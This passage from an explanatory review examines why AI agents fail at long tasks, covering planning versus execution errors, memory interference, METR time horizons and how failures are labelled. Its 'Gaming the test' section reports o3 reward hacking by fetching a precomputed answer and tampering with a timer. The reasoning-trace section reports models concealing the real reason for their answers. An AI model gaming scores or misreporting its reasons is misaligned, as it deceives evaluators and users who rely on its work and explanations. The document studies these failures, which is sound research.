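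The formula assumes that a model does not keep making the same mistake on the same move. Meyerson and colleagues found that it sometimes did, and that very long or badly formatted replies were a warning sign. They discarded these replies and asked again, which reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

The error rate per move hardly changed as the researchers added disks. This suggests that moves are no harder in a large tower than in a small one when a model makes them one at a time. It also suggests that Shojaee and colleagues' models failed at eight disks partly because they had to produce so many moves in one answer. The comparison is loose because the strategy and models differed between the two studies.

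Each request to GPT-4.1 mini involved at most one move of the million-step plan. The researchers chose the strategy and defined the steps, and a program passed the position along and counted the votes, so it would be a stretch to say that the model carried out the plan. Their success is good evidence that unreliable execution can be fixed from outside the model when the plan is already right and the steps are small, but it is not evidence about whether the model could have found the plan.

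Voting works less well on other tasks. Sinha and colleagues found that it improved Gemma3-12B's running totals only slightly. Pushkin and Abbé found moves in Checker Jumping on which a model's most common answer was wrong, so extra votes could not help. They instead asked for the next eight moves from each of several recent positions and combined the answers. With this method, o4-mini succeeded in 76% of attempts with 13 checkers on each side, whereas voting on single moves failed.

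They also found that when GPT-5.2 got the first of eight moves right, it tended to get the others right too. Earlier output may therefore help a model as well as harm it, and a system that always starts afresh gets neither effect. But the researchers did not insert these correct first moves themselves, so part of this pattern may come from easier positions, where a model is more likely to get every move right.

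### Real tasks

Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. In the dictionary task, a model that uses different words from those it was given will almost certainly get the wrong total. But when a task has several correct plans, an evaluator who counted every departure from the given plan as an execution error would sometimes penalize an agent that succeeded with a different one.

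Sinha and colleagues' task accuracy also does not count recovery, since one error fails the run even if the model corrects its total on the next turn. That is too strict for tasks where errors are easy to undo. In the agent runs that *When to Intervene?* (2026) analyses, agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones without help. The figure was 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the earlier one and 47.5% when it was not. An error that the agent has visibly corrected may therefore be a useful example in its context, unlike the uncorrected errors that Sinha and colleagues planted. But some types of error may just be easier to recover from, which would also make recovery more common when both errors are of the same type. Agents that recovered from one error could still fail the task because other errors remained.

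To see whether self-conditioning happens outside their own task, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated. The runs came from ALFWorld (household tasks), GAIA (questions for general-purpose assistants) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). They looked for agents that repeated their earlier mistakes until the run failed, and estimated that this happened in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA.

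These percentages are much weaker evidence than the dictionary experiment. Nobody edited the agents' histories, so we can't tell whether the agents would have done better without seeing their earlier errors. Many of the cases also look like planning failures. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. It may have been copying its own past behaviour, or it may have had no better idea of how to find the product. If it had no better idea, it would have started the same search again even with a clean history.

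## Do AI agents err the way people do?

Reason's categories of human error, which are slips, lapses and mistakes, depend on what the person was trying to do. If a person kept repeating a failed search, a psychologist could ask them. Models make errors that look like all three, but it is less clear what would count as a model's intention, and some of the causes are different from those in people.

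### What could count as an intention?

The simplest candidate for an agent's intention is a judgement it states before acting. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tests this with a game in which Gemma2 27B repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The model writes out a standard algorithm that scores each option, with a bonus for rarely tried options, then computes the scores and chooses. If it correctly identifies the highest-scoring option but chooses another, the error arose between the statement and the action, as in a slip. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

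*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) counts how often a model judges correctly but acts wrongly, and how often it does the reverse. In one setting, every task required an external tool, and the tests measured whether a model judged this correctly and whether it called the tool. For the version of Qwen3-235B that does not think before answering, correct judgements with wrong actions were more common than the reverse by 42.58 percentage points. On at least 42% of the tasks, then, the model correctly judged that it needed the tool but failed to use it properly. For the thinking version the difference was 1.96 points, which could mean that both kinds of mismatch were rare or that both were common.

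A correct judgement may also help little if it comes too late. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) therefore measures both how long agents take to detect a hidden change, such as a shift in customer demand, and whether they act on it. It compares the agents with a reference policy that has the same information. If the reference policy could see the hidden demand, part of its lead would come from knowing more, so the lead would not show how much the agents lost by ignoring their own conclusions.

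Many models also write a reasoning trace before they answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on, and proposes changing a step that should matter to see if the answer changes. In a similar test, described in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They planted a sentence in the trace telling the model to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. The "extreme" version gave hatred of humans as the reason, and the "plausible" version gave a milder one. They then asked the model why it had left out that choice.

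| Model | Named the obvious choice: no hint | Extreme hint | Plausible hint | Admitted the extreme hint | Admitted the plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The trace clearly affected the answers, but the models' explanations seldom mentioned it. One model said it had left Einstein out because he overshadowed other scientists. The plausible hints are probably the better guide to ordinary errors, since a model may deliberately leave an extreme hint out of its explanation. Even with plausible hints, two of the three models gave the real reason in at most slightly more than a third of cases. The researchers also seem to have asked for an explanation when the model had named Einstein, which would lower the rates somewhat, mainly for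 DeepSeek-R1.

A trace can influence an answer without showing which of its steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's effect by restarting small Qwen3 models from every step of a mathematics solution, 50 times per step, and counting how often they reached the same final answer. In one trace, two steps began with the question of whether there was an error in the setup. The first made no difference, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

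AI judges that read the traces identified the important steps only moderately well. A model that the researchers trained for the task did much better on solutions with wrong answers, but not on solutions with right answers. This is encouraging for diagnosing failures, but the result covers only mathematics.

Du and colleagues also found that with thinking, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions were likely to succeed from the first step, compared with 24% without it. They conclude that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began writing. But the model could keep reasoning after each restart, so a high chance of success at the first step may only mean that it could reliably work out the answer as it wrote.

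*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) offers more direct evidence of early decisions. In nine open models, internal activity often showed that the model had settled on an answer before the trace reached one. In those cases, an evaluator would be wrong to read the later steps as the reason for the answer. The measure is better at detecting when a model settles on an answer than at identifying what the answer means, and the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters.

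The last candidate is the model's internal activity, which researchers read with a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a particular piece of information inside a model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used probes on agents in simple grid worlds and found that the agents often represented the state of the world more reliably than they acted on it. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision and made the agent choose immediately, its choice followed the inserted text. Editing the internal activity directly gave them much less control over the choice.

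*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models earned less in games than they could have by acting on their own beliefs, whether a probe detected those beliefs or the models stated them openly. One objection is that a probe may find information that plays no part in the model's choice. The paper's answer is that failing to use accurate information is the very problem it describes. That is fair, but a model that never uses a belief has not formed an intention from it, so the error is closer to goal neglect than to a slip.

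For most evaluations, a plan the model states before acting is the best of these substitutes, because anyone can compare it with what the model then does. Explanations the model gives afterwards are the worst. With people, the ranking is nearly reversed, because psychologists know about most everyday slips only from people's later reports.

### Lapses without forgetting

In Altmann and Trafton's account of human memory, an unused goal fades with time and competes with older goals. A goal in a model's context does not fade as long as the system running the model keeps it there, but it may still compete with other goals.

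Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as a new example of visual art or a new tool, and asked for the latest value in each. Most models did well with 3 updates per category. As the number of updates grew, accuracy fell roughly with its logarithm, and most errors were older values from the same category. Accuracy also fell when the researchers held the text's total length constant, so length alone was not the cause. People do well on such tasks, and after a point, additional old values barely affect their performance. Telling people to disregard old information also helps them, but it barely helped the models.

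Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value in the same kind of stream. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was about 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. People in comparable experiments usually remember the latest information better, because it disrupts their memory of what came before. The models almost never invented a value, and more than 97% of their wrong answers showed no uncertainty.

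Individual models varied widely around the averages. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 and 170. Some scores must also reflect something other than interference, since one small Llama model recalled 0% of first values with 3 values per category and 76% with 300.

An agent might open an old version of a file because the new one has nearly the same name, much as a person solving a Tower of Hanoi puzzle might recall "disk 3 to C" from an earlier puzzle. This seems to be a lapse, since the agent had the correct information but failed to retrieve it. An experimenter can provoke lapses in a person by making them wait, but to provoke them in a model, the experimenter should add outdated values that resemble the current one.

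Models can also lose track of things that nobody wrote down. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that play a board game against themselves while pieces appear and vanish between moves. The record of moves is complete, but the model has to work out the current board from it every time.

If old material causes errors, removing it should help. In *HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo stated a subgoal, worked on it, and then replaced the detailed record of that work with a summary. It could retrieve the full record if needed. Across five tasks that typically take more than 20 steps, the success rate rose from 21% to 42%, and the context was 35% shorter.

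Better memory explains only part of this gain. On a task about changing a car tyre, success rose from 10% to 40% when the agent only stated subgoals and kept its whole record, and to 60% with the full method. Stating subgoals may improve the plan, so more than half of the gain could have come from planning. The success rates on this task are all multiples of ten, so the last 20 points may represent as few as two problems.

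When Hu and colleagues replaced the old record with only the last observation from each subgoal, instead of a summary, the agent succeeded 30% of the time, less often than with the whole record. Deleting old text is therefore not enough if the agent still needs some of the information in it. In Blocks World, over 80% of actions were still executable late in the task with the full method, while the ordinary agent's share fell below 10% after 20 steps. This looks like better execution, but an agent without a workable plan may also start trying impossible actions.

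### Do errors gather at the moves that need subgoals?

Students who had learned the recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi made most of their errors on the moves that required new subgoals (moves 1, 5, 9 and 13). The move-by-move data on models cannot show whether they do the same. Pushkin and Abbé tested o4-mini at each position and found low error rates everywhere. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports that GPT-4.1 mini, run twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, never got the same move wrong both times. But both teams gave the models a rule that needs no subgoals, so there was no reason for errors to be more common on those moves.

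The second result would be weak evidence even without this problem. At roughly one error per thousand moves, each run would contain about ten errors. Even if all of them fell on the 2,500 or so moves that need new subgoals under the recursive procedure, the chance that the two runs shared an error would be only about 4%.

Raju and Netrapalli also supplied a rule without subgoals. Shojaee and colleagues did try the recursive procedure, but they report how far models got before the first error, not how errors varied with the number of subgoals. Nobody seems to have published the test that would settle the matter, although it would be easy to run:

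1. Give the model the recursive procedure and ask for one move at a time in a single continuing conversation, without code.
2. After a wrong move, record the error and put the correct move in its place, so that every choice starts from the shortest path.
3. Sort the errors on odd-numbered moves by the number of new subgoals. Even-numbered moves are easy for other reasons.
4. Repeat the test with the rule that needs no subgoals.

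If load matters, errors should rise with the number of subgoals in the first version and stay level in the second. If they rise in both, something else makes the positions with more subgoals hard. Each game has to stay in one conversation, because a model that sees only the current position must work out all its subgoals again for each move. The test should also run models with thinking on and off, since thinking lets a model write its subgoals down.

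Testing this on the Tower of Hanoi would take many runs. With eight disks, 64 of the 128 odd-numbered moves need no new subgoals, 32 need one, and 32 need two or more. A model with a 1% error rate per move would make about one error every three runs on the moves that need two or more.

In Checker Jumping, errors cluster at a few moves, but Pushkin and Abbé found that these moves largely differed between models. o4-mini tended to drop a checker from a long row, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. They link this to models' known difficulty with copying long runs of identical symbols. The load on a model may therefore depend on how the evaluator writes out the board, and a count of human subgoals could miss this load.

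### Familiar puzzles and capture

Norman's driver set out for the fish store and ended up at home because the two routes were almost the same. Models make similar errors when a question closely resembles a famous one. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models riddles and lookalikes that needed only a literal answer. The models got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the lookalikes. They looked for a clever answer to about half of the lookalikes.

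Memorization of the originals seems to be part of the reason. Given the first 40% of a riddle, models reproduced the rest almost word for word in up to 43% of cases. Models that had memorized more riddles also solved more of them.

In an older example, Vazquez (2023), in *Artificial Neuropsychology*, gave three GPT models a disguised Tower of Hanoi in which they had to move three filter platforms between holes in the ground. A platform would break the one beneath it only if it weighed more than twice as much. The platforms weighed 1, 2 and 3, so the middle one could rest on the smallest, which allowed a solution in five moves. The models used the standard Tower of Hanoi method, which takes seven. A hint that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi did not reliably help, and GPT-4 broke platforms every time it was given the hint. Five programmers did better, but they averaged 6.4 moves without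 the hint, so at least some of them missed the shortcut too. The study is little more than an illustration, because it used models from 2023 and gave each only three attempts.

These errors may be rule-based mistakes rather than capture slips. The driver who made the capture slip knew that he wanted fish, but a model may have mistaken the lookalike for the famous riddle from the start. In that case, its error resembles that of Reason's doctor, who diagnoses flu during an epidemic and misses meningitis.

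Asking the model to restate the question before answering would help separate slips from mistakes. If it restates the lookalike correctly and then gives the famous answer, the error is more like a slip. Wang and Sun similarly had models describe the goal of the task first in their memory test. Accuracy still fell as updates accumulated, so misunderstanding the task was not the main problem there. Without such a check, most habit errors by models are probably best classed as mistakes.

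### Noticing errors

People usually catch their slips sooner than their mistakes. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) allows a rough comparison of people and models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. People recovered from 916 of 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal or subgoal (91%), and models recovered from 728 of 822 (89%).

In the same runs, models corrected 451 of their 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked (76%) and six of their seven execution errors. One would also expect people to correct a larger share of their execution errors, but seven errors are far too few to establish that models do. The model figures also come only from 119 successful runs, so they exclude any error that made a run fail. And players see the result of every move in a game, whereas models in Chattaraj and Raj's memory test had no indication that they had recalled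 an old value.

A fairer test of self-detection presents the same error both as the model's own and as someone else's. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) did this with 14 open models that answer without a reasoning step. The models corrected errors in a user's message much more often than identical errors in their own answers. Adding "Wait" after a model's own error removed most of the difference, so the models could evidently detect these errors but did not start checking for them unprompted.

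Hao and colleagues saw a related effect when they moved their planted hint. Models treated it as the user's request when it was in the user's message and as their own decision when it was in the reasoning trace. People, too, can be blind to their own errors, especially when they believe in the plan behind them, and Tsui's models resemble people defending a mistake more than people catching a slip. A person who makes a slip can compare it with what they intended, but a model may have only its earlier text, and its next step may build on an error already there.

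### Gaming the test

Some agents get a high score without doing the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes asking OpenAI's o3 to write a fast version of a program. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timer. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted this sort of behaviour, it consistently said no.

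o3's behavior fits Reason's category of violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. It was not a slip, because the code did what o3 had written it to do, and it was not a planning failure in the ordinary sense, because the plan would have earned the score. The evidence that it was deliberate is unusually good, since code that searches for a hidden answer and tampers with a timer is hard to write by accident. The case of GPT-4's broken platforms is much less clear. GPT-4 may have sacrificed them to save moves, or it may have misunderstood when a platform would break.

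A violation of this kind can also make a failed run look successful. An evaluator who checks only low-scoring runs for errors will miss it and credit the agent with a good plan and careful execution for a task it never did.

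## What does the fall in success with task length reveal?

Evaluators often have only final scores, but if the tasks differ in length, these scores may contain some information about why agents fail. A wrong plan can ruin a short task as easily as a long one, whereas a long task gives an agent more chances to make an execution error. How quickly success falls with length might therefore indicate which kind of failure is more common.

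### Two agents with the same score

Sinha and colleagues use a simple model in which an agent has a constant accuracy per step, *p*, and never recovers from an error. Its success rate over *L* steps is *p*^*L*, which falls to a given rate *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps.

This model leaves out planning failures. To include them, suppose that a share *q* of runs begin with a correct plan and that all other runs fail. The success rate *S* is then

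*S* = *q* · *p*^*L*

and its logarithm is

ln *S* = ln *q* + *L* ln *p*

A plot of ln *S* against *L* is a straight line. Its slope, ln *p*, depends only on execution. The line meets the vertical axis at ln *q*, which depends only on planning, because a task with no steps would have no execution errors.

The table compares two imaginary agents. The weak planner starts with a correct plan in 60% of runs and gets 99% of steps right. The weak executor always has a correct plan but gets only 98.5% of steps right.

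| Steps | Weak planner (*q* = 0.6, *p* = 0.99) | Weak executor (*q* = 1, *p* = 0.985) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 86% |
| 50 | 36% | 47% |
| 100 | 22% | 22% |
| 200 | 8% | 5% |

The weak planner and the weak executor score about the same at 100 steps, but perfect execution would raise the planner's score to only 60% and the executor's to 100%. The two are easy to tell apart on short tasks. At ten steps, 25 runs of each agent would usually be enough.

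Planning failures also shorten the horizon, which becomes ln(*s*/*q*) / ln *p*. The weak planner falls to 50% success after 18 steps and the weak executor after 46. The weak planner has no 80% horizon because it fails more than a fifth of even the shortest tasks.

### When the line misleads

The method assumes that *q* stays the same as tasks get longer. That is reasonable for a solver who knows the recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, because the same three lines work for any number of disks, but most longer tasks need longer plans. Suppose an agent has a 99.5% chance of planning each step correctly and a 99% chance of carrying it out. It completes *L* steps with probability (0.995 × 0.99)^*L*, or about 0.985^*L*, which is the weak executor's curve. This agent has a correct plan for 100 steps only 61% of the time, but scores can't distinguish it from the weak executor at any task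 length.

Execution failures can also look like planning failures. Suppose an agent always has a correct plan. Half of its tasks consist of easy steps, which it gets right 99.9% of the time, and the other half consist of hard steps, which it gets right 95% of the time. It completes almost no hard tasks of 100 steps or more, so its overall success is 46% at 100 steps and 41% at 200. A straight line through those two points reaches 51% at zero steps, so an evaluator would wrongly conclude that about half of the runs began with a bad plan.

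Recovery can have the same effect. An agent that goes off course on 1% of steps and has a 4% chance per step of getting back will be on course about 80% of the time at the end of any long task. The line is then flat and meets the axis at 80%, again even though no plan was bad. If the agent instead corrects half of its errors immediately, the line stays straight but its slope reflects only the remaining errors, so an agent with 97% accuracy per step would look like one with 98.5%.

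An error rate that rises during a run bends the line the other way. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell during a run, partly through self-conditioning. Raju and Netrapalli's formula for accumulating errors can give 94% success at 50 moves and 50% at 100, and a line through those points meets the axis at 176%. The evaluator can tell that the model is wrong in this case because success can't exceed 100%. But a gentler bend could raise the apparent *q* from 60% to 100%, and the evaluator would then miss every planning failure.

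### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of success against task length come from METR, which introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, people attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages their successful times. It then runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve to the results:

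*S* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls. The curve always starts at 100% for the shortest tasks, so it has no equivalent of *q*.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours by March 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

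The models did worse on the more open-ended work in the update. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well a model plans other kinds of work.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work or how many steps it can take. Agents often need fewer actions than people, for example when they write a whole program in one go. A typical long task in METR's set is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, rather than repeating a short task many times. Such a task probably needs more planning as it gets longer, and when it does, scores cannot separate planning from execution.

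The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The interval is wide because the suite had few very long tasks and many of their human times were estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The stable trend is reassuring for forecasting but doesn't help with diagnosing failures, which depends on the shape of the curve.

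The short end of the curve matters most for estimating *q*, but METR has had trouble fitting it. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and under the logistic curve such failures are almost impossible. METR (2026) tested the effect of these failures by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's results were now strictly better, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

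In another version, METR multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, which amounts to setting *q* at 99.5%. It chose this figure with human reliability in mind, since people fail perhaps one trivial task in 100 or 200, rather than estimating it from the models' results. Even an accurate estimate would not measure only planning, because a badly formatted answer or a broken test can also fail a run regardless of its length.

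### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. This is the *p*^*L* model with human minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

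If the proposal is right, the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise.

A few planning failures would also explain the gap. If a share *q* of runs start with a correct plan, the predicted ratio becomes ln(0.8/*q*) / ln(0.5/*q*), which equals the measured 0.25 when *q* is about 0.94. This means that about 6% of runs would have to start with a wrong plan, but a single noisy ratio is not enough evidence that they did.

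Ord took the rough fit to a constant failure rate as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. People's success fell more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, where a constant rate would give about 6%. They may have been better than agents at fixing their errors. Ord also pointed out that the data mixed people of different abilities, which slows the fall in the same way as mixing easy and hard tasks.

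By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used the Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to change. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length *t* is

*S* = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as tasks get longer when *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were significantly below 1 for every model, and most were around 0.6. The estimate for people was about 0.37. The table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

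| Task length | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Typical agent (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of the horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

METR's data record only whether each run passed or failed, not when it went wrong, so they can't show whether agents become more reliable as they work. The failure rate falls from shorter tasks to longer ones, but the comparison is between different tasks. Any of the causes that flatten the line could produce this pattern, including bad plans at the start, a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and recovery. The result is therefore compatible with Sinha and colleagues' finding that accuracy drops within a run, which came from following the same simple task from turn to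 turn.

We also cannot tell from the data which curve is right. According to Ord, METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long. When METR compared its curve with eleven alternatives, the Weibull curve and several others predicted unseen results about equally well. The best predictor was a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model. Very short tasks would help METR choose between the curves and estimate *q*, but it would need many more of them, and a few broken tests could distort the result.

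Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the use of human time itself. They reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If the failure rate per human minute were constant, an agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 21% of thirty-minute ones, but the flat difficulty implies that it would do almost as well on both. Over that range, human minutes are a poor substitute for the number of steps, and the slope gives no usable estimate of *p*.

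### What repeated runs add

All these curves pool many tasks, so *q* is ambiguous. A value of 0.6 could mean that an agent always finds a correct plan for 60% of tasks and never for the rest, or that it has a 60% chance of finding one on every attempt at any task. Both would give the weak planner's scores, but if the agent attempted each ten-step task six times, it would solve 60% of tasks at least once in the first case and 99% in the second.

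METR's repeated runs look more like the first case. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would succeed on only about 2% of tasks and fail on another 2%. The results evidently depended more on the task than on luck. Nguyen and Fithian's model therefore allows a given AI's runs on the same task to be correlated, even after accounting for how difficult the task is for AIs in general.

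GPT-5 may have been able to plan some of the tasks it always failed. A Tower of Hanoi solver with the right procedure and 99% accuracy per move would fail all six attempts at nine disks about 97% of the time because the solution is so long. Its slips would come at different moves, whereas a solver with the wrong-peg rule would build the same tower on B every time. As a rule of thumb, failing the same way every time suggests a faulty plan, while scattered failures suggest execution slips.

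Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how scattered models' failures are. They ran models at least 30 times on each question and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from run to run. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model goes wrong in the same way every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

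On science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, although their accuracy was similar. By the rule of thumb, execution failures make up a larger share of errors in longer runs. But errors may also make runs longer, since an agent that has gone off course may take extra actions to recover.

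One experiment by Hägele and colleagues comes closer to separating planning from execution. They trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

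Error-incoherence was meant to distinguish consistent pursuit of a wrong goal from erratic behaviour, and it can miss the difference between a bad plan and bad execution. For software repairs, it is calculated only from which of the task's tests the agent's code passed, so two runs that fail the same test for unrelated reasons count as the same failure. If the agent passes a single test with probability *m*, the error is 1 − *m*, the squared bias is (1 − *m*)² and the variance is *m*(1 − *m*). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is just *m*, the pass rate.

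Suppose a Tower of Hanoi solver executes perfectly but tosses a coin to decide where the smallest disk goes first. It succeeds half the time, and all its failures are planning failures. A solver that knows the rule but slips in half of its runs fails only in execution. If the evaluator scores only success or failure, both have an error-incoherence of 0.5. An evaluator who also checked the final positions could identify the coin-tosser, because its failures all end with a complete tower on B, but not an agent that chose at random among many bad plans, because its failures would be scattered, like those caused by slips. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so their plans can easily vary between runs.

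The rule also fails in the other direction, when a particular step reliably confuses the agent. In Pushkin and Abbé's Checker Jumping experiments, o4-mini had a good strategy but got certain positions wrong more than half the time. These were execution errors, but they recurred in the same places, as errors from a bad plan would.

Combining several answers does not show whether an agent failed at planning or execution. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. Similarly, a majority vote would select the right plan for an agent that picks it in 60% of its runs. Voting can therefore fix a planning failure, yet fail to fix an execution failure if the agent usually slips at the same step.

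## Can the cause of a failure be read from the transcript?

Final scores are consistent with too many explanations for a failure, so many evaluators read the transcript, the full record of an agent's outputs, actions and observations in one run. They give each failed run a label such as "planning error" or "memory limitation". The percentage of failures under each label depends heavily on how the evaluators defined the categories and which step they chose to label, so it is not a direct measure of why agents fail.

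### How labelling works

An evaluator first needs a set of categories. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds its categories from the transcripts of agents that research questions on the web. Three language models explained each error in free text, and the researchers then grouped 4,631 short phrases from these explanations into 18 kinds of fault, in six families.

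The evaluator must then decide which error to label, because a failed run usually contains several. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) found 841 errors in 148 runs, nearly six per run. One option is to label the first error, meaning the earliest step that is wrong given the state before it. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) label the first part of the task that the agent fails, but ignore errors that it corrects without harm. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) prefer the decisive error, meaning the one whose later effects best explain the failure. If an agent mistypes a file name, corrects it and then deletes the wrong file, the typo is the first error and the deletion is the decisive one.

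People can do the labelling, or a language model can act as judge. A judge can label thousands of runs, so evaluators usually have people label a small sample and check how well the labels agree. The standard measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

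Suppose two people label 40 failed runs as planning or execution failures. They agree on 32 runs (80%), and each labels 28 (70%) as planning failures. They would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of runs by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52.

### Are most failures planning errors?

One large set of labels comes from HORIZON, the benchmark in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. Its researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on web, operating-system, database and robot-arm tasks. They made short tasks longer by inserting extra steps or by joining several tasks together. Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed, and a model judge sorted the failures into seven categories:

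| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Environment | Something changes or breaks, or the agent does not notice a change |
| Instruction | The instruction is unclear, or the agent misses part of it |
| False assumption | The agent treats something unchecked as true |
| Planning error | The agent chooses bad steps, a bad order or a wrong action |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent stops applying something it was told or had learned |
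| Memory limitation | The agent can't keep or retrieve all the information it needs |
| History error accumulation | An early error persists and distorts later steps |

Two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.61. If they used the seven categories equally often, they disagreed on about a third of the runs. If they labelled over half of the runs as planning errors, as the judge did across the whole set, they disagreed on roughly a quarter. With only 40 runs, the margin of error on this kappa is about 0.2 either way.

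The judge's agreement with one of the experts was higher, at 0.84. That is encouraging, but the judge must have disagreed with the other expert more often, so it may have learned one person's way of classifying failures.

Planning errors were the most common category in every domain:

| Domain | Failed runs | Planning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 582 | 74.9% |
| Operating system | 1,282 | 36.7% |
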